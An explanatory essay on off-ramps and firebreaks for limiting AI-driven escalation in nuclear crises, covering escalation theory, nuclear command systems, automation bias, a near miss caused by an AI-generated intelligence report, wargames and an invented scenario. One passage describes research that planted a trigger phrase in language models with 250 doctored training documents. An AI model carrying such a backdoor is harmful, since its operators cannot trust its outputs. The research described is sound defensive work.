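# Off-ramps and firebreaks for limiting AI-driven escalation in nuclear crises

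## What are off-ramps and firebreaks?

Off-ramps and firebreaks are ways to keep a crisis between nuclear-armed states from turning into nuclear war. An off-ramp is an opportunity for the parties to stop escalating and back away with no more political damage than their leaders can accept. It can be a mediator's proposal or a statement worded so that both governments can claim success. A firebreak is a barrier between one level of violence and the next, above all between conventional and nuclear war. It may be a norm, a command arrangement or a technical stop. Strategists developed most of these ideas for crises in which people read the warnings, drew up the options and carried the messages. Armed forces are now using artificial intelligence in that work, which raises the question of how well the older tools will work when machines shorten the time for decisions, distort information or advise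 leaders.

### Three ways a conflict escalates

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. This definition follows *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study for the US Air Force by Forrest Morgan and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. Because escalation depends on what the people fighting consider significant, a heavier bombardment of the same targets may not count, while a small change can. When NATO first used cruise missiles in its 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners chose them because they suited the target, but Serb leaders saw their use as a major escalation.

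Escalation is deliberate when leaders knowingly cross a line. In the First World War, Germany began sinking merchant ships without restriction, hoping to strangle the British economy. This helped bring the United States into the war against Germany. Leaders may escalate for direct military gain, as Germany did, or to send a signal, for example by setting off a single nuclear explosion as a warning.

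Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as crossing a line. When United Nations forces pushed into North Korea in 1950, American leaders considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. China had tried to signal that it would, but too subtly, and did not realise that the Americans had missed the warning. Two more years of war followed. Scholars had trouble identifying China's line even decades later. Historians long assumed that the approach to the Yalu river, on the Chinese border, had provoked China, but later work in Chinese records, which RAND cites, suggests that the line was the 38th parallel, far to the south.

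Accidental escalation comes from an act nobody in authority intended, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised strike. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

The London case also shows how the forms overlap, since one navigation error led to two deliberate decisions. A strike that a leader orders because of a false report of an enemy attack is even harder to classify. The order is deliberate, but its cause looks much more like an accident. Faulty warning software could lead to such a strike, and a remedy aimed only at the leader's intentions would not fix the software.

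### Kahn's ladder and Freedman's escalator

The best-known picture of escalation is the ladder that Herman Kahn, a physicist turned nuclear strategist at RAND, set out in his book *On Escalation* (1965). It has 44 rungs and, by the count of a review in The Harvard Crimson (1965), six thresholds. The bottom rung is an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, and the top is "spasm war", in which a country fires everything it has. The New York Review of Books placed the American raids after the 1964 Tonkin Gulf incident among the lowest rungs.

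Kahn put a show of force at rung 5 of his escalation ladder and large conventional war at rung 12. Rung 15 is "barely nuclear war", which he thought both sides might accept as an accident or a limited affair. But the list in the Georgetown Security Studies Review shows that the threshold he named "no nuclear use" comes after rung 20. This explains why some accounts put first nuclear use at rung 15 and others near the middle of the ladder. Even at rung 38, after many strikes on missile silos, Kahn hoped that both sides might spare each other's cities.

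In 1991, Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of strategy, compared escalation to riding an escalator. "Escalators can go down as well as up," he wrote, and they seldom run straight from the bottom floor to the top. Riders can get off at stages in between and think about where they are going. For the study of off-ramps, these places to stop matter more than the number of steps.

This criticism applies only partly to Kahn himself. He described the ladder as a convenient list of options and wrote, in a passage reprinted by the Hudson Institute, that none of its paths was "necessarily or inexorably to be followed". According to the magazine Prospect, he chose the image partly because people can climb down a ladder. He also suggested an alternative, a lift in a seven-floor department store. Freedman told Prospect that the ladder is "too neat", and dangerously misleading for readers who meet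 it without Kahn's explanations. Freedman's escalator image is most useful for countering the assumption, encouraged by the ladder, that each step leads naturally to the one above.

Morgan and colleagues at RAND found two further faults with the ladder metaphor. It ranks unlike acts in a single order, though nobody can know in advance whether an enemy will consider the first conventional bombing of a city worse than the first gas attack on a military target. It also implies that each step up is deliberate, when states can stumble into escalation. They preferred the image of a treacherous mountainside, with the worst violence at the bottom. A commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposed its own term, "wormhole escalation", for conflicts that jump erratically between levels. If modern crises move this way, states may pass some of Freedman's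 landings before anyone notices them.

De-escalating is harder than escalating. Kahn observed that one aggressive party can start a quarrel, but it usually takes two to reach an agreement. Some steps, such as the first use of a new kind of weapon, are practically impossible to reverse while the war lasts. Conflicts can escalate by accident, but accidental de-escalation is, in the words of the RAND study, "essentially unheard of", so someone has to arrange it deliberately.

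### How "off-ramp" changed its meaning

Cold War strategists rarely used the word "off-ramp." It gained currency in 2008 through Admiral Michael Mullen, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. His column in Joint Force Quarterly's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2008) issue called for a new model of deterrence with high standards of nuclear readiness, credible threats and an answer to terrorism. Mullen discussed off-ramps as part of credibility, arguing that a credible force had to be flexible enough to act in proportion, raise and lower tension, and change course when deterrence was about to fail. He argued that "on-ramps and off-ramps" gave a measure of control in conflict and a chance for both sides to solve problems more carefully. People have since dropped "on-ramps" from the phrase, along with much of the idea that off-ramps are part of a system of threats.

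By May 2025 Heather Williams and Nicholas Smith Adamopoulos were using the term for ways in which both sides can back away while saving face. Their essay, CSIS's *We Need More Off-Ramps for Nuclear Crises*, treats off-ramps as a neglected companion to deterrence and arms control, and divides them by who or what opens the exit:

- **Communication.** Leaders explain themselves to each other directly, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did by letter in 1962. The method assumes that escalation came about inadvertently or by accident, and that leaders will leave the road once they understand how the other side sees it.
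- **Third parties.** An outside state presses the opponents to stop. The United States has repeatedly played this part between India and Pakistan.
- **Control of the narrative.** Each government describes the outcome to its own public in a way that makes stopping look like success. After the ceasefire of May 2025, India and Pakistan each presented the fighting as a military victory.

The types differ in what they require of a leader. A message may only need to correct a fact, while a victory story needs a domestic audience willing to believe it. Williams and Adamopoulos suspect that many off-ramps fail because of domestic politics more than diplomacy. They also concede that victory stories can feed nationalism and make the next crisis worse. They think the most valuable thing an off-ramp provides may be a pause.

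However, a government may also pause to gain an advantage. Kahn pointed out that after the fall of France, Hitler deliberately avoided provoking the British, hoping to weaken their will to continue the war. A government facing an offer to stop has to judge whether its opponent wants peace or a better position.

### The two meanings of "firebreak"

In forestry, a firebreak is a strip of cleared ground that a fire cannot easily cross. In the 1960s Alain Enthoven, a US defence official, applied the word to the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Kahn quoted Enthoven's description of this line as a qualitative distinction that both combatants could recognise "and agree upon if they want to". Kahn thought no other line in war was as clear or as easily understood.

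Over time the idea became conventional wisdom in the United States and Western Europe. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a defence think tank, has described this view as holding that conventional arms could still win wars and achieve political aims, while nuclear arms could not. In *Escalation and Nuclear Option*, the strategist Bernard Brodie objected that the firebreak theory made decisions depend on a barrier and neglected what the enemy intended. Whether the firebreak holds back escalation remains in dispute.

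In its newer sense, a firebreak is a safeguard against the dangers of AI in nuclear operations. The term is used this way in the title of a joint project by the Arms Control Association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network. *Firebreaks*, the European Leadership Network's outline of the project, describes the aim as a menu of specific policies for preventing the worst harms. The term "automated firebreak" is narrower and refers to a stop built into military software that blocks or suspends machine-initiated actions that could lead to nuclear escalation.

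A firebreak blocks a step whether or not anyone in the crisis chooses to stop, while an off-ramp works only if leaders take it. Suppose a warning program wrongly reports an attack and a second program begins preparing a reply. A software stop, which is a firebreak, can halt the preparation even if every official still believes the report. A hotline, which is an off-ramp, can help only if somebody picks it up and trusts the answer.

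The contrast is sharpest for technical barriers. A firebreak that consists of a norm holds by default, without new negotiations in each crisis, but a determined leader can cross it, as Enthoven's phrase "if they want to" implies. A lock or a software stop is harder to ignore, though its owner can usually remove it.

### Nuclear command and the software around it

Many of these barriers would have to sit inside nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The term covers the sensors, links, procedures and people through which a state warns, orders and restrains its nuclear forces. The American version serves an arsenal of more than 3,700 weapons and comprises over 250 separate programmes, sensors and other capabilities. Its purpose is to ensure that the weapons are always available to the president and never used without proper authority. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial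 Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a report on a workshop of nuclear and AI specialists, lists five functions:

- Situation monitoring gathers intelligence, tracks forces and gives warning of an attack.
- Planning prepares options in advance, so that leaders need less time in a crisis.
- Decision-making brings political and military leaders together to assess events and consider whether to use nuclear weapons.
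- Force management maintains the weapons, trains the crews and disperses the forces.
- Force direction carries authentic orders to the forces, including the order to stop.

Monitoring errors matter most when a state is prepared to launch on warning, which means firing after its sensors indicate an incoming attack but before any warhead has landed. Entanglement, the sharing of systems, sites or data between nuclear and conventional forces, creates a different danger. An attack on a shared satellite may be meant to blind an army but look like the start of a nuclear strike.

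AI can enter NC3 at any of these points. Unlike traditional software, which follows rules that people wrote, machine-learning systems find patterns in large amounts of data, so they can behave in ways their designers did not foresee. Some classify or forecast, for instance by picking out missile launchers in satellite photographs. A large language model is a machine-learning system trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write answers, summaries and plans. ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. These models can produce false statements in confident prose, and even specialists often cannot fully explain a particular output. AI already helped with early warning and signals processing in 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but public reporting left it unclear whether any part of NC3 used systems that generate text.

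A decision-support system is software that gathers information, assesses it or proposes options for a human decision-maker. It may contain a language model or something much simpler. One system might combine radar and satellite data into a single picture of an attack, and another might rank the possible responses. The workshop participants thought AI fairly safe for maintenance and logistics, where people have time to check the results. They considered decision support one of the riskier uses because the stakes are high, reliable data are scarce and checking is difficult.

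Human control, often called keeping a "human in the loop", is the commitment that a person and not a machine decides on the use of nuclear weapons. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence, can weaken that control. People sometimes follow a machine's instructions even when they can see reasons not to. A president could make the final decision, as the commitment requires, and still be approving the software's top-ranked option by default.

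### What each tool can address

The RAND study matches each form of escalation with a remedy: deterrence for deliberate escalation, clearer thresholds for inadvertent escalation, and training, rules of engagement and firm command for accidental escalation. The main tools for limiting escalation also differ in which of these forms they address.

| Tool | What it does | Escalation it can address |
|---|---|---|
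| Weapon thresholds | Mark a line that both sides can recognise | Mainly inadvertent |
| Separate command systems | Keep attacks on conventional forces from looking like attacks on nuclear ones | Inadvertent |
| Human control of launch | Requires a person's decision before nuclear use | Accidental, especially a launch begun by a machine |
| Automatic stops in software | Block or suspend machine-initiated actions | Accidental, and inadvertent where designers foresaw the danger |
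| Longer decision time | Lets leaders check a warning before they respond | Accidental, and deliberate responses to false information |
| Crisis channels | Let one side explain an act or ask about it | Inadvertent and accidental |
| Face-saving settlements | Lower the political price of stopping | Deliberate, once leaders want a way out |

No tool in the table removes a government's wish to escalate. A norm may make leaders hesitate and a settlement may give them a reason to reconsider, but a government that understands the risks and still expects to gain can cross the threshold or decline the settlement. Williams and Adamopoulos interpret some of Russia's conduct in Ukraine as deliberate escalation that better communication would not have prevented.

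The remedies can also work against one another. Military measures that deter a deliberate attack may make accidents more likely. Steps that reassure an opponent, and so reduce the danger of misunderstanding, may also convince it that its rival is afraid to fight and that it can safely push harder.

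## How can AI speed up or distort a nuclear crisis?

AI can worsen a nuclear crisis without controlling nuclear weapons. A commander who uses AI in a conventional war may destroy something the enemy's nuclear forces depend on, and an analyst who relies on a chatbot may send leaders a false report. Most of the dangers researchers describe involve people acting on software output, and many begin outside nuclear command.

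### Where armed forces use AI in 2026

Little is publicly known about the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report on a February roundtable of more than 60 specialists, treats AI as already present in some NC3 components but does not identify them. Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026) that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the US Department of Defense, though work continued on NC3 cybersecurity. The department was concentrating its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used AI for analysis and planning in its war with Iran that year. Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) notes that outsiders do not know how any given country uses AI for any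 specific task in nuclear command.

Evidence about China is indirect. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. The study covered published requests, so it would have missed a secret programme.

The known military uses of AI are in conventional war and intelligence, and a crisis could escalate from either to the nuclear level.

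### Faster fighting leaves less time for diplomacy

In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces struck more than 10,000 targets, or about 360 a day. AI helped US and Israeli forces track objects, choose targets and work out whether a strike had succeeded. Iran also used AI for targeting. A military analysis quoted in AI Frontiers described the resulting cycle of hiding, firing and hunting as a "90-second war" that went on for months.

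Diplomacy is slower because a mediator has to reach both governments, and each government has to consult its generals and perhaps its allies before it answers. If the armies attack hundreds of targets in the meantime, the mediator's proposal may be out of date. One side may have lost the ground it was going to trade, or a strike may have killed the people a pause was meant to protect.

At the Federation of American Scientists roundtable, one panellist argued that delay in answering a possible nuclear escalation can itself calm a crisis, because human channels make governments slower and more restrained. Delay also gives leaders time to reject bad ideas. AI Frontiers says leaders tend to fix on the first proposals they hear, and recalls that American officials put forward many of their most dangerous options early in the Cuban missile crisis and later dropped them. AI-guided missiles that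 manoeuvre around sensors could leave even less time to reconsider.

The war with Iran shows that AI can speed up a military campaign, but not that this speed leads to nuclear escalation. According to AI Frontiers, nobody has linked the use of AI in that war to the nuclear scenarios that worry researchers. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A fast campaign might end a war before either side becomes desperate, but a nuclear-armed state that is losing quickly is the opponent most likely to consider using nuclear weapons as a last resort.

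### Fused data can give false confidence

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) describes the best-documented recent case, which began with a cargo manifest. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

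An analyst at Special Operations Command had used AI twice to produce the report, according to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), a summary of CNN's account. The analyst first put intelligence about the cargo into a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an official intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely and discovered how the analyst had made it. The military then called off the operation, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), an AFP wire story.

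The second step may have done as much damage as the first. Officers are used to trusting that format because it used to mean that trained people had weighed the sources. Software can now produce the same format without anyone weighing them, and a reader cannot tell the difference.

The account rests on four anonymous sources, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Biddle (2026) writes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have required a boarding, a violent Chinese response and then several further decisions to escalate, any of which might not have happened. Still, this was a near miss between two nuclear powers, and a last-minute human check kept it from going further.

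Early-warning data could produce the same kind of false confidence at a higher level. In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, which then showed a large Soviet attack. Recognising the mistake required looking outside the warning data. Lin argues that an AI assessing all of that data would almost certainly have declared the attack real, since a realistic exercise tape contains the same signals as an attack.

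This goes a little too far. Officers in 1979 resolved the alarm by checking with the warning sites, whose own sensors showed no missiles, and software with separate links to those sites could in principle have made the same comparison. The comparison is useful only if the sources are independent. Ten feeds that agree because they all passed through one corrupted computer are no better evidence than one feed, but a screen showing "ten sources agree" looks far more convincing.

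Such software is hard to test because no one has data from a nuclear war. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the gap between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. A system that has learned what an adversary's submarines and launchers do in an ordinary year may treat everything they do in a crisis as a sign of attack, including steps meant only to protect them.

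### Automation bias

A false assessment does less harm if people question it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado in March and an American F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, an advisory body to the Pentagon, later found that the system worked largely automatically and that the crews had learned to trust its software.

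Colin Holbrook and colleagues have since measured this tendency more closely in experiments, reported in their 2024 paper *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants identified targets for a simulated armed drone as enemies or civilians, and then a robot gave its opinion, which was in fact random. In most cases where the robot disagreed, participants changed their minds, although the researchers had warned them that it could be wrong.

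Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found a less uniform pattern in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, also from 2024. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI adviser. People who knew least about AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most inclined to defer to it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course on AI could make officers more likely to trust it too much.

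The participants in both experiments were civilians, and none faced the prospect of killing millions. Officers in a warning centre have training and procedures that the participants lacked. They also have superiors waiting for an answer and a much stronger reason to fear dismissing a real attack. It is hard to say which of these differences would matter more.

Checking also requires skilled people, and an army may keep the human check in its rules after losing most of those who could perform it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a campaign in which planners missed a note saying that one target was a school. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's early AI projects, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also said that the targeting profession had declined over two decades, and that as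 early as 2017 he could barely find people for the work.

### Menus that leave out diplomacy

Leaders in a crisis mostly choose among options that someone else has prepared. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), a set of survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, shows how much the list of options can affect decisions even when everything on it is accurate. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, use those results to argue that current AI could help cause a nuclear war by amplifying ordinary human weaknesses.

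In one experiment, participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran, which a nuclear strike on a major city would end sooner, sparing American troops. Among those told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% preferred it to continuing the ground war. Among those told it would kill 2 million, 27.6% did, so a death toll twenty times higher lowered support by only four percentage points. Psychologist Paul Slovic uses the term "psychic numbing" for this failure of feeling to keep pace with the number of victims.

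When participants then saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40%. Support rose because the larger strike made the smaller one look moderate.

As Slovic and Lin describe it, the choice was between different ways of continuing to fight, and negotiation was not an option. A military planning program could also omit negotiation, even if its code had no defects and every entry it displayed was correct. If its designers asked for courses of action and gave it doctrine, force tables and target lists, it would produce options for armed forces. It would leave out a phone call to the enemy's president because that is another ministry's responsibility. The leader might then spend the available minutes comparing strikes.

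The survey involved no AI and no officials, so it supports the claim about menus better than the claim about AI. Human staffs also write lopsided lists. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, goes further, arguing that decision-support systems may systematically push leaders towards aggression by speeding up decisions to use force. Whether they do would depend heavily on what their designers asked for. A program could just as easily put a diplomatic option at the top of every list, something few overworked staffs do.

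### Forged evidence and poisoned data

In 2016 a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. The Israeli defence ministry then said the story was fictitious. In *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, Johnson (2021) uses the episode to revive a Cold War fear that a third party might provoke two nuclear powers into fighting each other.

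Forgers can now produce convincing video, audio and satellite pictures, and AI Frontiers reports that American and Pakistani leaders have both reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online. An essay excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI enabled corruption of the information environment* (2026) argues that fabricated material overloads analysts and shortens the time for decisions, even when no single fake convinces anyone for long. In a crisis, staff who are busy disproving fake videos have less time to study real ones. Leaders may also dismiss an authentic message as a fake and so lose an off-ramp.

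No one has shown that any of this has yet produced a military clash between nuclear powers. A denial was enough to end the 2016 incident, and both governments had time to read it.

An attacker can also poison a model's training data, adding doctored examples so that the model later makes a chosen mistake. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 doctored documents were enough to plant a trigger phrase in language models of several sizes. The phrase only made the models produce gibberish. Making a classified warning system mistake a decoy for a missile launcher would be much harder, since the attacker would need to know what data the system learned from and gain access to it. But the owner of a poisoned system might notice nothing until the trigger appeared, perhaps on the first day of a war.

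### Fear for hidden missiles and submarines

Nuclear states hide some of their weapons so that no enemy can destroy them all in a first strike. Submarines stay hidden at sea, and launchers on trucks move between concealed sites. A government that is confident its hidden weapons would survive an attack can wait during a crisis, because it will still be able to retaliate later.

AI could weaken that trust by finding faint patterns across data from many sensors. Lin writes that an adversary able to locate submarines this way would be more likely to attempt a disarming first strike. The Federation of American Scientists roundtable considered how a state that expects to lose its weapons in such a strike may feel pressure to use them first.

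Fear of an AI capability can do harm even if the capability does not exist. AI Frontiers cites the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, supposed Soviet leads over the United States that turned out to be imaginary but still contributed to the Cuban missile crisis. An "AI gap" would be even harder to disprove, because outsiders can count missiles but have little idea how well a rival's software works, and the rival has reasons both to boast and to conceal.

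There are good reasons to doubt that the hidden forces will soon become easy to find. Finding a submarine once is of little use unless the attacker can track it, and the attacker would need to locate nearly all of them at the same time. The country that owns the submarines can also use AI to plan patrols or produce decoys. Cautious defence ministers may still find these arguments less reassuring than engineers do.

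### When two automated forces meet

Each army can test its autonomous systems only against its own idea of the enemy's, because neither side will reveal its real ones. AI Frontiers concludes that the real systems will probably first meet in a live crisis. The worry is that weapons could react to one another as automated trading programs did in the "flash crash" of 2010, when they drove share prices down within minutes.

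The closest thing to evidence comes from wargames with human players. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame about a future conventional crisis in East Asia. Players commanded forces with widespread AI and autonomous weapons, and could choose how much autonomy to give the machines. Some players increased it to signal resolve. The speed of the systems led to inadvertent escalation. The researchers also concluded that machines might be worse than people at recognising signals, including signals that the other side wanted to stop.

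This was one exploratory game set in an imagined future, and it is more useful for showing how players behaved than for estimating a rate of escalation. The players used autonomy as a threat without being told to. If real commanders do the same, they will be deliberately removing human judgement from their forces when tension is highest.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs the wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) with Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer. The paper reports on a crisis game that 580 people played in small groups. The designers varied whether a group had a secret cyber weapon that could disable the enemy's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and whether it learned that its own NC3 might be vulnerable to one.

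Vulnerable players showed no strong tendency to strike first with nuclear weapons, which had been the standard fear. The groups with the cyber weapon caused more concern, because confidence in it encouraged aggressive attacks on the other side's nuclear forces. As a secondary effect, vulnerability led some players to hand launch authority down the chain of command or to automate it.

The game tested cyber weapons, not AI, but fear alone did not make its players shoot, which casts doubt on part of the argument about hidden submarines. Commanders may be more dangerous when they believe software has found every enemy launcher than when they fear being found.

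A third set of games points towards restraint. Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) presented national security professionals with crises in which an enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. They escalated less after losing the drone because there was no crew to avenge. Uncrewed systems may therefore make some incidents less likely to escalate, provided that people still decide how to respond. For the RAND players, the crisis escalated when machines responded before they could.

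### Does AI make nuclear war more likely?

Slovic and Lin, like AI Frontiers, expect people to make the decision in a nuclear crisis but think AI could lead them to make it badly. AI Frontiers attributes this risk to arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed, while Slovic and Lin focus on the leader's mind. In their imagined exercise, AI correctly detects missile launchers on the move, and trouble starts because a worried official reads the movement as a possible threat.

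They disagree about how much AI could sway a leader. AI Frontiers argues that politicians are too sure of themselves to give up the most important decision of their lives or to follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. It adds that China's system reserves the launch decision for one man, who does not want to share it. These arguments are plausible, and they make a deliberate handover of launch authority unlikely.

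But confidence protects leaders only from advice they can recognise as advice. The officers preparing to board the Chinese ship did not know that a chatbot was involved, so they never chose its judgement over their own. Information usually passes through many hands before it reaches a president, and even a confident president can be misled by a false premise in the briefing.

Others think AI could make crises safer. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay by Leo Keay for the British defence institute RUSI, proposes running many simulated crises so that leaders can see where escalation tends to get out of control and where it can be contained. Keay wants the simulations to map possible routes and doesn't promise that they would predict events. Lin, who also warns of AI's dangers, accepts that it could help resolve conflicting signals about an attack more quickly. Better information has calmed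 a nuclear rivalry before. American analysts dropped the missile gap from their estimates in 1961, after reconnaissance satellites had photographed the Soviet Union and found very few long-range missiles.

The same information can reassure one side and threaten the other. Software that shows a president that the enemy's launchers are still in their garages removes a reason to panic, but it also reveals where to strike them. Using AI to check whether a warning is genuine, or to run simulations before a crisis, avoids this problem, and these uses are the optimists' strongest cases. But they do little about the danger best supported by evidence, that an ordinary official will act quickly on false information that looks authoritative.

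### An invented scenario: the radar at Cape Hallam

In this fictional scenario, two nuclear-armed countries, Arvania and Belmark, have been fighting a conventional war over a strait for three days. Neither wants a nuclear war. Belmark uses its radar at Cape Hallam both to guide its air defences and to detect incoming nuclear missiles.

- **02:00.** An Arvanian planning program, told to clear a path for aircraft, produces a list of 40 targets. Cape Hallam is seventh. The program's database describes it as an air-defence radar. Its other role appears only in a file that belongs to Arvania's nuclear planners, which the program cannot read.
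- **02:06.** A targeting officer approves the whole list, having spent an average of nine seconds on each target.
- **02:19.** A cruise missile destroys the radar.
- **02:20.** Belmark's missile-warning centre loses its view to the north. Its software combines the loss with a correct report that Arvania moved some mobile nuclear launchers the previous evening. Arvania moved them to protect them. The software gives a 78% probability that Arvania is preparing a nuclear attack.
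- **02:24.** Belmark's president joins an emergency call. The duty general reads out the figure. Nobody on the call knows how the software reached it.
- **02:27.** A forged video of Arvania's defence minister promising to "finish this tonight" spreads online. Belmark's analysts start checking it.
- **02:29.** A decision-support system offers the president three options: disperse the nuclear launchers, attack Arvania's launchers with conventional missiles, or prepare a limited nuclear strike. Contacting Arvania is not among them.
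- **02:31.** The president chooses dispersal, which seems the most cautious, and asks for a plan for the conventional attack.
- **02:34.** Arvanian satellites detect Belmark's launchers leaving their bases. Arvania's software classifies the movement as preparation for a nuclear launch.
- **02:36.** Arvania's commanders, who believe that they have hit an air-defence radar, can think of no innocent reason for the movement. They wake their own president. In Belmark, the general says that the attack on Arvania's launchers must begin by 02:45 if it is to catch them in the open. The two presidents have not spoken.

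## Does the line between conventional and nuclear weapons hold back escalation?

By 02:36 in the Cape Hallam scenario, both countries have moved their nuclear launchers, and one general wants to attack the other side's launchers. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon. According to the firebreak theory, this matters most because it leaves both governments a clear place to stop.

### Why "no nuclear weapons" is the obvious limit

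Enemies at war can seldom negotiate limits. The classic argument is that they can therefore keep only limits that each side recognises and expects the other to recognise. Differences of kind are easier to recognise than differences of degree, and the plainest difference of kind in modern war is between nuclear and conventional weapons. That makes "no nuclear weapons" the limit that two frightened governments are most likely to settle on without talking.

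The economist Thomas Schelling developed the first two premises in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). One of his examples was poison gas, which the main armies in Europe held in reserve during the Second World War but did not use on the battlefield. "No gas" needed no explanation, whereas "some gas" would have required both sides to arrive separately at the same answers about how much, where and against whom.

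Alain Enthoven, the defence official who named the firebreak, promoted the nuclear version in public speeches, including a much-noticed one in Los Angeles in February 1963. His allies considered and rejected a limit on the size of nuclear weapons. They argued that an enemy could mistake the size of a bomb, or deliberately exaggerate it, and reply with a larger one. They also wanted bigger conventional armies in Europe so that weakness would not force NATO to cross the nuclear line.

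No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In his 2005 Nobel lecture, Schelling called this absence of nuclear use the "most spectacular event of the past half century". The record is consistent with the theory that the line between conventional and nuclear weapons holds back escalation, but does not prove it. In a 1965 RAND memorandum, Brodie attributed American restraint in Korea mostly to special circumstances: the United States had few bombs, underestimated what they could do to targets such as bridges, and wanted to save them for a Soviet attack in Europe. Only his fourth reason, the fears and objections of allies, has much to do with a firebreak.

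### Brodie's objection and the reply

Brodie agreed that nuclear weapons were different in kind, and had written in 1959 of a "vast watershed of difference" between using them and not using them. But he objected to relying on a "mechanical barrier" to prevent escalation when the outcome depended on what each side wanted and feared. A Soviet commander who blocks a road to Berlin, expecting no resistance, will probably retreat when he meets some, but a government that has decided on a major war is a different problem. Brodie wanted the choice of weapons to depend on which kind of enemy action it was meant to counter, and he thought that using a few nuclear weapons, or threatening to, might sometimes check a war.

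He also suspected that the theory would encourage violence below the line. Its keener supporters seemed to him to assume that both sides would escalate with conventional force until they reached the line, then gladly stop. He admitted that they would not have put it this way, but he saw good reasons to think that the line would be harder to hold after months of heavy fighting than at the start.

According to Brodie, supporters of the firebreak replied that a belief in inevitable nuclear escalation may help prevent a war but becomes much more dangerous once one has started. An army that expects every battle to turn nuclear has little reason to hold back. The supporters therefore wanted Moscow to accept the firebreak, and thought it eventually would. Brodie thought their weighing of the risks was reasonable but mistaken.

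His side of the argument has aged worse. He wrote when the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, and he relied on Soviet leaders knowing that they would do worse at each higher level of violence. That advantage disappeared when the Soviet Union caught up. He also thought that a government could fairly easily tell a probe from a determined attack. Both governments fail to do this in the Cape Hallam scenario, partly because of their software, and a limit that anyone can see is most useful to governments that are bad at reading each other's intentions.

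### When a trusted line makes war look safer

Brodie's worry about violence below the line resembles the stability-instability paradox, which scholars usually trace to an essay that Glenn Snyder also published in 1965. If two states can destroy each other, neither dares to start a nuclear war. But if both also trust the firebreak to keep a smaller war conventional, that war becomes less frightening and therefore more tempting.

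Brodie's best example was the Cuban missile crisis. He thought Soviet leaders gave way quickly because they believed that any fighting with the Americans, even a warning shot at a merchant ship, could lead to general war. If they had shared American ideas about firebreaks, they might have held out longer. He also noted that China entered the Korean War after watching the Americans fight for five months, sometimes desperately, without using nuclear weapons. He said only that this could be relevant, and his caution seems right because China had other reasons to intervene.

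The same reasoning applies below the level of open war. The U.S. Army's *The Role of Cyber Conflict in Nuclear Deterrence* argues that the paradox allows low-level cyber threats to multiply, mostly between nuclear-armed states.

The size of the effect is hard to measure. India and Pakistan fought in May 2025 and stopped without using nuclear weapons. Confidence in the line may have made both governments readier to fight, but the line may also have kept the fighting limited. AI changes how much risk a given conventional war carries. A leader who accepts a limited war because the last one stayed limited may be relying on experience from slower fighting, when there were fewer chances for a machine or a tired officer to hit the wrong target.

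### Judging an attack by the weapon or by the damage

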